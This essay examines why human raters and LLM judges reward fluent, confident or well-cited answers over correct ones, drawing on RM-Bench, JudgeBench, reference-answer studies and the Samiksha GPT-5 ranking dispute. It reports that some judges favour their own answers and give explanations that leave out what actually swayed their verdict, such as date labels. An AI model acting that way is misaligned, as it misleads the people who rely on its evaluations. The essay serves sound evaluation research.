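Suppose raters notice the error 30% of the time (d = 0.3) and, when they miss it, choose the wrong answer 75% of the time (s = 0.75). The wrong answer then wins 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, even though raters never choose it when they notice the error.

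Suppose one of two answers is better written but wrong. Let d be the share of raters who spot the error and choose the other answer, and let s be the share of the remaining raters who pick the better-written one. The wrong answer gets a majority whenever d is below 1 − 1/(2s). If s is 0.75, that limit is one third. Even if every rater who misses the error picks the wrong answer, it loses its majority once more than half of all raters spot the error.

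A single vote share cannot reveal both numbers. If the wrong answer wins 51% of the votes, the raters may have missed every error and been almost indifferent to polish, or they may have caught nearly half the errors and otherwise always chosen the smoother answer. Pairs in which both answers are correct give a separate estimate of s, because they contain no error to spot. Wu and Aji's experiment included such pairs. From their Elo ratings, a fluent correct answer should beat an ungrammatical correct one 61% of the time with the crowd and 58% with the experts. Using those figures for s gives these estimates of d:

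| Raters and error in the fluent answer | Fluent wrong answer's expected score | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, several major errors | 51% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Crowd, one minor error | 58% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Experts, several major errors | 22% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Experts, one minor error | 54% | 0.58 | 0.06 |

By this estimate, the two groups liked good grammar about equally. The experts did better against major errors because they acted on about four times as many of them. A single minor error had little effect on either group's choices. The figures are rough, and d combines noticing an error with considering it serious enough to decide the vote.

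These experts were not specialists in the topics, so much of their advantage may have come from careful briefing. Specialist knowledge should help most with errors that only a specialist could recognise, though familiarity with a topic made no clear difference among the programmers Kabir and colleagues studied.

More time helps if raters use it to check facts, as the graduate students who fact-checked Chatbot Arena answers did. Paying raters for accuracy may not be enough, since Ye and colleagues note that the illusory truth effect persists when participants have an incentive to be accurate. Asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first see it seems to reduce the effect, which suggests that raters should look for errors before forming an overall impression.

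A reference answer makes checking much easier, because the rater can compare two texts instead of having to know or look up the fact. An experiment in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) shows how much a relevant fact can help. Before judging a statement such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", 126 students in Freiburg saw either a useful hint (here, that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not) or an irrelevant one. The gap between how often they called true statements true and how often they called false ones true was 4.1 standard deviations after useful hints and 2.2 after irrelevant ones. If a reference answer raised d from 0.3 to 0.9 in the illustration, the wrong answer's share would fall from 52.5% to 7.5%.

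#### Does knowledge come before fluency?

The model assumes that raters who know better will act on that knowledge, but psychologists disagree about whether people do. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer. Their data fit a fluency-first account, in which people judge a statement true if it feels easy to process and consult their memory only if it doesn't.

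In the illustration, a fluency-first rater might pick the smoother answer on impulse half the time and check for errors the other half, guessing if the check finds nothing. With two equally correct answers, this rater would also choose the smoother one 75% of the time. But if the smoother answer were wrong, a fluency-first rater who could spot every error would still choose it 50% of the time, while such a rater in the original model would never choose it. Making raters better at spotting errors would therefore help much less if fluency came first.

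*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* supports the knowledge-first account. A modified knowledge-first model explained the older data about as well as the fluency-first model. A new experiment with 198 people added obviously false statements, and the knowledge-first model fitted its results far better. Repetition raised belief in the obviously false statements by only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. The knowledge-first model also did better in the experiment with hints, though it did not fit those results well. Useful hints did not reduce the effect of repetition. People seem to use knowledge first in most judgments, but this does not remove every effect of fluency.

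#### When style changes the chance of spotting an error

The formula treats d and s as separate, but an answer's style can affect both. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers marked assertive answers as wrong only 9% as often as the researchers estimated those answers were wrong. For cautious answers, the figure was 57%. If we use these figures for d and keep s at 0.75, a wrong answer wins 68% of the time when assertive and 32% when cautious. A confident tone could therefore sway readers more by hiding errors than by pleasing them.

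There is no good reason to expect that clumsy prose, because it takes more effort to read, will make raters read more critically or check facts. In one well-known experiment, people solved more trick mathematics problems when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on the number solved. The hard-to-read fonts slowed people slightly without making them reason more carefully. Badly written answers may affect readers differently from hard-to-read fonts.

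The model also leaves out raters who notice an error and vote for the answer anyway. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, so under the model they could have preferred a wrong answer in at most 39% of the relevant comparisons. The rough estimate from their choices was 43%. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be noise, but some participants may have noticed a mistake and still found the clear explanation more useful.

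### Good writing as evidence of competence

Trusting good writing can be reasonable. A person who doesn't understand a subject will usually struggle to explain it clearly, and someone who writes carefully may also be careful with facts. Wänke and Hansen (2015) suggest in *Relative Processing Fluency* that relying on fluency may be rational.

Suppose half of all writers know their subject, and 80% of these write fluently, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 100 writers, 40 are fluent and know their subject, and 20 are fluent but don't. A reader who trusts fluent writers will be right two times in three, which is better than guessing. If everyone then uses a language model to polish their writing, and 98% of both groups produce fluent text, fluent writers are no more likely than others to know their subject. The numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on the two groups becoming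 equally fluent.

In economics, a *separating equilibrium* is a situation in which a signal reliably distinguishes two groups, usually because one group finds the signal too hard to send. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that language models have ended this situation for professional-sounding prose, but that readers still trust such prose as if it were hard to produce. In an experiment with 81 people, fluent fabrications received an average rating of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference well within chance. Participants could tell them apart when the researchers added an accurate visual signal of each text's provenance. The experiment shows that fluent fabrications can be convincing, but it doesn't show that fluency was the reason, because it didn't compare them with awkward ones.

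People can change how they interpret fluency. In Unkelbach and Greifeneder's (2013) general model, a feeling of ease affects a judgment only if people attribute it to something relevant, and they interpret it partly by how well it has predicted the truth in their experience. Unkelbach had tested the effect of experience in 2007 by giving people easy questions with feedback. The true statements always appeared in faint print and the false ones in clear print. When people later judged statements they were unsure about, they were more likely to believe the faint ones.

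Chatbot users could also learn that fluency is a poor guide to correctness, but they would need similar feedback. If they never find out that an answer was wrong, they have no reason to be more cautious about later ones.

#### Translation and long explanations

Machine translation had this problem before chatbots did. People often use it because they cannot read the original, so they can tell whether a translation reads well but not whether it is faithful. In the pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), Martindale and Carpuat surveyed how people responded to good translations, to accurate but awkward ones, and to fluent ones with the wrong meaning. Participants reacted strongly to awkward language and were much less concerned about wrong meaning.

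Fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness in literary translation. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, analysed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammatical patterns resembled those of novels originally written in English, and used a separate model to estimate faithfulness. The correlation between the two was −0.04 overall and −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words, where 0 means no relationship. Choosing the more natural-sounding paragraphs would not have helped a reader find the more faithful ones, and might have led to slightly less faithful choices. Both measures are automatic, however, and the result may not extend to practical texts, where translators less often have to choose between natural wording and closeness to the original.

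Length can mislead people much as fluency does. A person who writes a long explanation has probably put some work into it, but a language model can write one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

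### Fluency as part of quality

Someone who votes for the better-written answer may be right to do so. An answer is of little use to a person who cannot follow it, and a correct instruction can be dangerous if awkward wording leads the reader to misunderstand it. In Oppenheimer's first experiment, the applicants wanted to study English literature, so clumsy word choice was a fair reason to doubt them.

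The strength of this argument depends on how bad the writing is. The clumsy answer about boiling water is ungrammatical, but most readers would still learn from it that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Its faults would only slow them down by a few seconds and perhaps irritate them. Worse writing could leave them unsure which temperature was lower, and the answer would then fail at its main task. The *Samiksha* checklist includes both kinds of problem, but an evaluation could reasonably penalise unclear meaning much more heavily than a missing article.

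The argument justifies choosing the clearer of two correct answers, and so a value of s above one half, but it does not justify a low d, because a rater who misses an error has not weighed it against clarity. Clear writing also makes a false answer more harmful, since the reader understands it more easily and is more likely to act on it.

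## Do automated judges also reward polish over correctness?

Automated judges often reward polish over correctness, mainly when they have no reliable way to check an answer. Good judges catch most errors when they are given a correct reference answer, and they tend to be stricter than people. Without a reference, they accept many fluent wrong answers, and their written explanations can leave out what changed the verdict.

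In an early experiment by Wu and Aji, GPT-4 penalised bad grammar even more heavily than major factual errors. Elo ratings based on its judgments imply that a fluent answer with major factual errors would beat a correct but ungrammatical one 63% of the time. GPT-4 did notice the errors, since the ratings imply that the correct answer would win 97% of the time when both answers were fluent.

### Tests that set style against substance

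In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, models' style scores correlated at 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, since the judge's overall impression may have influenced its verdict on style.

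Their second experiment is more informative because they changed one property of the top-scoring model's answers at a time and measured how much its score fell. An obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in every answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by only 13%. People would probably penalize rude answers heavily too, so the 96% drop is not clearly a mistake for a judge of human preference. The small penalty for false statements is harder to justify, though the experiment doesn't show whether the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed them or gave them little weight.

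Arena-Hard-Auto scores also followed measured ability less closely than human votes did. Across eight leading models, the scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks with known right answers. Chatbot Arena's ratings, which are based on human votes, had correlations of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. With only eight models, this difference is weak evidence.

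*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test made of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. For the adversarial pairs, the researchers made the wrong answer attractive, often by giving the instruction to a weak model and a similar but different instruction to a stronger one. The better-written answer then addressed the wrong request. GPT-4 chose correctly in 94% of the ordinary pairs but averaged 73% on the adversarial ones.

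Adding a few rules to the prompt, such as one to prioritize whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction, raised the score from 73% to 81%. So part of the problem was that the plain prompt set no priorities. Some weaker judges, including ChatGPT, did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, but Zeng and colleagues had deliberately kept pairs that misled ChatGPT.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from substance more cleanly. It tests reward models on 1,327 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and the bad answer has the more elaborate style in three of them. In those three kinds of comparison, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, scored the good answer higher only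 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

In one example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about quantum mechanics being paradoxical then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

Developers have since replaced all these models, and length seems to sway newer judges less than the weaker ones that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 across the judges it tested, though with only one set of instructions. Two judges in production use still had a position bias above 0.10, so evaluators still need to swap the order of the answers.

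Current models also do well when they have detailed criteria to mark against. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked legal research against rubrics and agreed with the majority verdict of human experts, with kappas of about 0.72 and 0.73. GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter than the experts, passing 66.3% of the items against their 67.7%. But the rubrics specified what to look for, so these figures don't show how often the same models would accept a fluent wrong answer without one.

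Researchers are still studying style bias in reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests corrections for it on the hard comparisons from RM-Bench and on JudgeBiasBench. JudgeBiasBench is a newer collection that covers seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness, flattery and appeals to authority.

### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

*JudgeBench* removes most of the difference in style between right and wrong answers by having GPT-4o write both. Each of its 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer to a difficult question on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. As a judge, GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when it drafted its own answer first.

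GPT-4o did better than guessing each verdict at random, which would score only 25% because a judge has to be right twice on each pair. But it still failed on about half the pairs, and a preference for polish can't explain much of that when the same model wrote both answers.

The judge's ability to solve the questions explains more. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. On coding, however, Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. It judged 81% of all pairs correctly, including all 42 coding pairs, but only 68% of the general knowledge pairs, where longer reasoning may not supply a missing fact.

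Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, examined the link between solving and judging question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set in Zheng and colleagues' study. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then acted as judges and tried to pick the right answer from pairs with one right and one wrong. The table shows the kappa between three of these judges and the experts:

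| Judge | Judge's own attempt at the question | No reference | Own attempt as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If GPT-4o never declared a tie, a kappa of 0.30 would mean it picked the right answer in about 65% of pairs, and 0.83 would mean about 92%. The questions it got wrong may have been harder to judge for other reasons too, but it judged most of them correctly when it was given the correct answer.

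GPT-4o's own attempt was no substitute on those questions and may have made its verdicts worse, though the margins of error overlap. Having a judge solve the problem first, as Zheng and colleagues did, should therefore help mainly with problems it can solve.

A reference also has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had checked, so checking a model's answer may be a reasonable alternative to writing one from scratch. Skipping the check is risky, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with their MT-Bench questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

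### How judges behave without a reference

LLM judges tend to give incorrect answers too much credit when they have no reference answer to check against. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human ratings of a sample. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it isn't a typical error rate.

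*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern when 12 judges rated answers one at a time. Scores clustered near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look strong on their own. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, found the same problem with feedback on computer programs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and also judged whether such feedback was valid. Most of them accepted nearly all of it, whether or not it was correct, and a model's Elo rating did not predict whether it would catch the mistakes.

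A judge cannot detect some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this careful, well-written reply found no fault with it in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it identified one that gave a price per square foot.

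Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on statements that people had already checked against source texts. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty statements a judge flags and the share of sound statements it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the source improved accuracy much more than paying for a stronger judge did.

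A reference answer cannot always replace the source. It helped with questions that have a single right answer. For news summaries, giving the judge the article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that identify real errors), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge may have mistaken harmless differences from the reference for faults. The three researchers work for a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions they recorded in advance failed, so their measurements are more useful than their theory.

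When a judge has the right answer, it often makes the opposite mistake and rejects correct responses. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's marks with people's marks on the same answers about statutes, with the official answer available. The judge passed only about 3% of the answers that people marked wrong, but rejected 15% of those they marked right. It rejected some of these because they left out detail, although what they said was true.

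### Assertive wording as a tie-breaker

A judge can very strongly prefer confident wording and still seldom pass a wrong answer. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) turned 320 short factual questions into 5,120 test answers. Each question had a right and a wrong answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English, and each answer had a plain version and one hedged with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always had a reference answer and could declare a tie.

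When both answers were correct, the judge chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. When the hedged answer was correct and the assertive one wrong, it chose the wrong answer in only two of 1,280 pairs. When it rated answers one at a time, it accepted nearly every correct answer, hedged or not.

The preference did so little damage because the judge almost always spotted the error. In the formula from the previous section, (1 − d) × s, d is the chance that the judge spots the error, and s is the chance that it chooses the assertive answer when it has found no error. Here s is almost 1, but d is about 0.998. If d were 0.7, the same preference would let the assertive wrong answer win about 30% of the time. A judge without a reference could easily have a d that low, though the experiment didn't test one.

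Datta and Baitalik do not call the result a general bias against hedging. They tested one judge with one prompt, on short questions with reference answers. A plain reply is naturally closer to the reference answer than a hedged one, and the judge may have chosen it for that reason. The choice is also defensible. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is a better answer than "probably Paris", because the hedge suggests needless doubt. Caution is more useful in long answers to disputed medical questions, which the experiment did not include.

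In the study's pilot, which used 80 test answers, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Much of the difference came from unnatural or ambiguous Hindi in the templates, and rewriting the templates removed it.

### Influences that the judge's reasons leave out

Most judges can explain their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations reveal influences such as style. They gave six judges pairs of answers with an invented label after each, for example stating that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. They then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged, so any consistent change in the verdicts had to come from the labels.

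On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date than when the second one did. Four of the six judges, including GPT-4o, never mentioned the date in their explanations on these questions. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned it in about half of theirs, but the date labels influenced them just as much.

A date label can be relevant to a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. Its effect on creative writing is harder to justify. The label shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices there by 71 points, yet none of its responses mentioned the label. The judges also favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as human, and human over AI, and their responses almost never mentioned these labels.

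The models are now old and each condition had only 100 pairs, so the effects may differ in size for current judges. The method is still useful because it can show that a judge's explanation is incomplete. Reading the explanation alone cannot show this, since a judge may cite an answer's accuracy when something else influenced its verdict.

#### Citations

Citations can make an answer look reliable whether or not the sources support it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 votes by researchers on SciArena, an arena for scientific questions, and had four openly available models judge the same pairs of answers. They used a regression to separate the effects of citations from those of length and content.

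Researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources. Each standard deviation increase in that range raised their preference by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 to 7.5 points for the judges. Researchers also preferred answers with fewer citations in total. Skywork-Critic was the only judge with a clear preference for fewer citations, and its preference was much stronger than the researchers'.

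In a second set of 169 comparisons, people penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. The automated judges showed no comparable penalty. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people could open the sources and the judges could not, but such a mismatch is visible without opening them.

Hou and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the reference lists. Scrambled titles or false dates made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer, so the judges did not ignore the references. But future dates, which are plainly impossible, reduced an answer's chances less than wrong dates in the past did. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles lowered them by only 2 to 4 points. The judges seem to have responded to how the references looked without reliably checking whether they made sense.

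### Why judges favour polish

One explanation is training on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher by minimising

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ converts the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula has no information about why anyone made a choice. If people tend to choose long or confident answers, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving such answers higher scores, even when they are wrong. Developers then train chat models to earn high scores from the reward model, and a chat model may keep the same tastes when it acts as a judge. Judges that developers fine-tune directly on human ratings inherit the raters' biases as well, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes.

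The results from RM-Bench fit this explanation, but preference training does not always make a judge favour longer answers. Of the four judges in the citation study, Skywork-Critic was the only one trained specifically to judge preferences, and the only one that did not favour longer answers. The other three favoured longer answers on SciArena, even though the researchers who voted there did not. The choice of training examples probably matters more than whether a model has had preference training.

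A second possibility is that judges like text they find easy to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. *Perplexity* summarises how surprising a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over all tokens)

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.1 it is 10. Conventional, grammatical prose usually has low perplexity, and so does text that resembles the model's own writing. If low perplexity raises a judge's score, which would be the machine counterpart of processing fluency, the judge will favour smooth answers over clumsy ones and its own answers over those of other models, whatever their content.

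The second prediction, *self-preference*, has some support. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that early work found judges favoured their own answers, and that later work linked this to how familiar the text was. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or when the reference was their own attempt.

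Another possible reason, besides low perplexity, is that a model often makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. It will then accept its own wrong answer even if the wording has no effect on its judgment. *JudgeBench* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64% of pairs correctly when GPT-4o had written both answers, but only 45% when it had written both itself. Since both answers in each pair came from the same model, authorship could not have favored either one.

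Recent evaluations have found little self-preference when judges have something concrete to mark against. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference once judges had reference answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful self-preference when judges marked short answers in English and Swahili. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge ranked the newer Claude Opus 4.7 fifth, while judges from Google and OpenAI ranked it second and third.

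*Legal Research Bench* also reports that judges were not lenient towards models from their own family, citing the fact that each judge agreed least with experts about models from its own provider. This is weak evidence, because a judge that was too lenient towards its own family would also disagree with the experts.

The remaining explanation is that the judge cannot tell which answer is right and relies on style instead. This explanation has the best evidence, because giving the judge a reference answer tests it directly. If GPT-4o's choices had mainly reflected a preference for style, a reference should have made little difference, but it raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong. The improvement does not seem to come simply from drawing attention to content, because when Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a random reference from another question, overall agreement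 was about the same as with no reference (0.50 and 0.46).

In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 could tell fluent errors from fluent correct answers, yet it still ranked answers with bad grammar below answers with major errors, so an inability to detect errors does not explain every result. The ranking looks like a preference for good grammar, though it could come from preference training or from the high perplexity of ungrammatical text. In Marioriyad and colleagues' study, invented labels changed the verdicts while the answers stayed the same, so the perplexity of the answers cannot have caused those changes.

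An experiment could separate the two sources of the preference for smooth text by having the same model judge answers with the same content but different perplexity, before and after preference training. If the model already favored smooth text before the training, human ratings could not be the only cause.

### Where judges catch more errors than lay raters

Automated judges can be better than ordinary raters at finding errors even when they weigh them badly. When one of two fluent answers contained several major errors, GPT-4's ratings favoured the correct answer 97% of the time, compared with 83% for Wu and Aji's experts and 59% for their crowd workers. But GPT-4 had an unusual advantage, because it had written the errors itself and so could probably produce the correct facts.

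Automated judges should have the largest advantage over lay raters on questions that the judge can solve but a lay rater would need specialist knowledge or a long time to answer. These include many programming and mathematics questions, and o3-mini got a perfect score on the coding pairs in JudgeBench. JudgeBench argues that crowd workers would be unreliable on such pairs, but it does not test this.

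The advantage can disappear when the facts are obscure or the judge knows the language less well. In *Pariksha*, invented facts seemed to mislead GPT-4, which had to rely on what it already knew, whereas people could look the facts up online.

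## Why did Indian evaluators and automated judges disagree about GPT-5?

In early 2026, *Samiksha* reported that four automated judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, while native speakers of 11 Indian languages ranked it last. The paper called this the "GPT-5 paradox" and attributed the low human scores to jargon, wordiness, language errors and advice that didn't suit Indian conditions, which the judges seem to have largely overlooked. But much of the disagreement depended on how people gave their ratings. When the speakers chose between two answers instead of scoring one at a time, they ranked GPT-5 second.

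### How the study worked

Three organisations ran the study: Karya, which pays people across India for data work; Microsoft Research India; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance. They asked 14 civil society organisations what people want to know about health care, law, education and finance. Native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions they might ask in daily life. One speaker had diabetes and didn't feel like taking tablets, and another worked in a pharmacy and wanted a course on new medicines.

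Seventeen models answered the questions, with instructions to use the questioner's language and stay under 400 words. The researchers left three models out of the human evaluation because their output was poor or inconsistent. Karya's workers made about 150,000 assessments of the other 14, some standalone ratings and some pairwise comparisons.

Standalone ratings combined the two checklists described earlier, for language and content, with the question about trust and a question about whether the answer showed no, partial or complete understanding of the rater's local context. Each of the four parts gave a score from 1 to 3, and the overall score was their average.

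The automated judges were Qwen3-235B, Sarvam-M, Kimi-K2 and Gemma 3 27B, and they used the same rubrics for standalone ratings. All four were also among the models evaluated, and three ranked themselves second. None came from OpenAI, so a judge's preference for its own answers cannot explain GPT-5's first place.

| GPT-5's rank | People | Automated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone ratings | 14th of 14 | 1st of 17 |
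| Pairwise comparisons | 2nd of 14 | 1st of 14 |

### What people disliked about GPT-5's answers

In standalone ratings, people put GPT-5 last for language and for trust, and in the bottom five for content and local relevance. To find out why, Bhat and colleagues read 4,749 rated answers from five models. They describe GPT-5's answers as wordy, abstract, and full of jargon and abbreviations. Its answers in Indian languages also had language problems, and its advice was often too general for an Indian user to act on.

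One example came from a contract worker who earned very little, had no written record of the salary from the employer, and felt unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested talking to the personnel department, resigning and asking for a final settlement, or claiming unpaid wages under labour law. Bhat and colleagues thought this advice took too little account of the worker's position and did not explain realistic next steps.

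That question was in Indian English, and people did not rank GPT-5 in the top five for any language, including Indian English. Mistakes in Indian languages therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Similar faults appear in other sampled answers, which the researchers do not attribute to a particular model. A Gujarati answer translated "stepping stone" and "work-life balance" word for word. A Bengali answer about paying electricity bills recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. The models had not been told where the user lived, so the second mistake is partly due to the design of the test.

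These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. They concentrated on answers with medium or low scores, where they would have found faults with any model. They also did not rewrite GPT-5's answers in plainer language to see if the ratings improved, so it is unclear how much each fault mattered.

The automated judges found almost nothing wrong with GPT-5's content, language or local relevance. They gave it an average of 2.78 out of 3 overall but only 2.20 for trust, so its other three scores must have averaged about 2.97. The prompt for language listed grammar, word choice and flow, so the judges had been told to check for the problems they missed. Local relevance was harder for them to assess, and Bhat and colleagues say that a judge with only the question and answer cannot be expected to do it well.

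The researchers suspect that GPT-5's answers contain linguistic patterns that automated judges score highly, but they don't identify any. A simple preference for longer answers is unlikely to be the cause, because these judges gave shorter answers higher scores on average.

The result may not apply to later models. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. They gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 9.30, mainly because GPT-5.5 sounded more natural and used a more suitable level of formality. The study covered only 72 answers and did not include GPT-5.

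### A small gap between first and last

The difference in scores is smaller than the ranks "first" and "last" suggest. In the human standalone ratings, the best model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, averaged 2.68, and GPT-5 averaged about 2.43. On language, GPT-5 scored 0.26 below the best model, Gemma 3. Each of the first two problems a rater ticks lowers the score by one point, so GPT-5 had roughly one extra problem for every four answers.

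The overall gap of 0.25 is too large to come from chance variation between answers. Scores between 1 and 3 cannot have a standard deviation above 1, so with about 1,000 ratings per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most 0.045, less than a fifth of the gap. The gap could still be misleading if stricter raters happened to assess more of GPT-5's answers.

Ranks in the middle of the table are much less reliable. The standard deviation of the 14 models' averages was only 0.06, so a change of a few hundredths of a point could move a model several places. When two people rated the same answers, their rankings had the same top three but differed moderately in the middle.

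The automated judges also scored the top two models almost equally, with GPT-5 at 2.78 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct at 2.77, but people clearly preferred Qwen.

### Why people ranked GPT-5 higher in pairs

In pairwise comparisons, people ranked Gemma 3 first, with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next close behind. GPT-5 came first in Kannada and Telugu, second in education and finance, third in health care and fourth in law. It won more often than nearly every other model, even though it had the lowest language score in standalone ratings.

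The scoring method may explain part of the disagreement. The two checklists subtract points for faults and give no credit for an unusually useful answer. Suppose one answer solves the user's problem thoroughly but has a spelling mistake and a clumsy phrase, while another is plain and only adequate. If neither has any other fault, the first scores 1 for language and 3 for everything else, an average of 2.5. The second scores 3, but someone choosing between them might well prefer the first.

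People may also have checked answers less closely when comparing them, as raters' comments in *Pariksha* suggested. If so, the standalone ratings would better reflect GPT-5's faults, and the comparisons would better reflect how much those faults affected people's choices. Bhat and colleagues did not test either explanation.

People also seem to have used different standards when scoring answers one at a time and when comparing them in pairs. The average standalone score was 2.57 out of 3, which suggests that most answers had few problems. Yet in comparisons, people called both answers bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time.

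The judges and people came much closer to agreeing on GPT-5 in this format, although the judges preferred it far more strongly. The judges rated it 2489, compared with 2143 for second-placed Kimi-K2. Under the Elo formula, GPT-5 would win about 88% of comparisons with Kimi-K2 given that 346-point lead. Among human raters, even the top model, Gemma 3, won only 54.5% of its comparisons. Part of the difference comes from ties, which people declared in about a quarter of cases.

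The judges' instructions for comparing answers covered helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, completeness and safety. They included readability but did not mention grammar or word choice, so a judge following them would have had little reason to mark GPT-5 down for awkward phrasing.

### How weak was the overall agreement?

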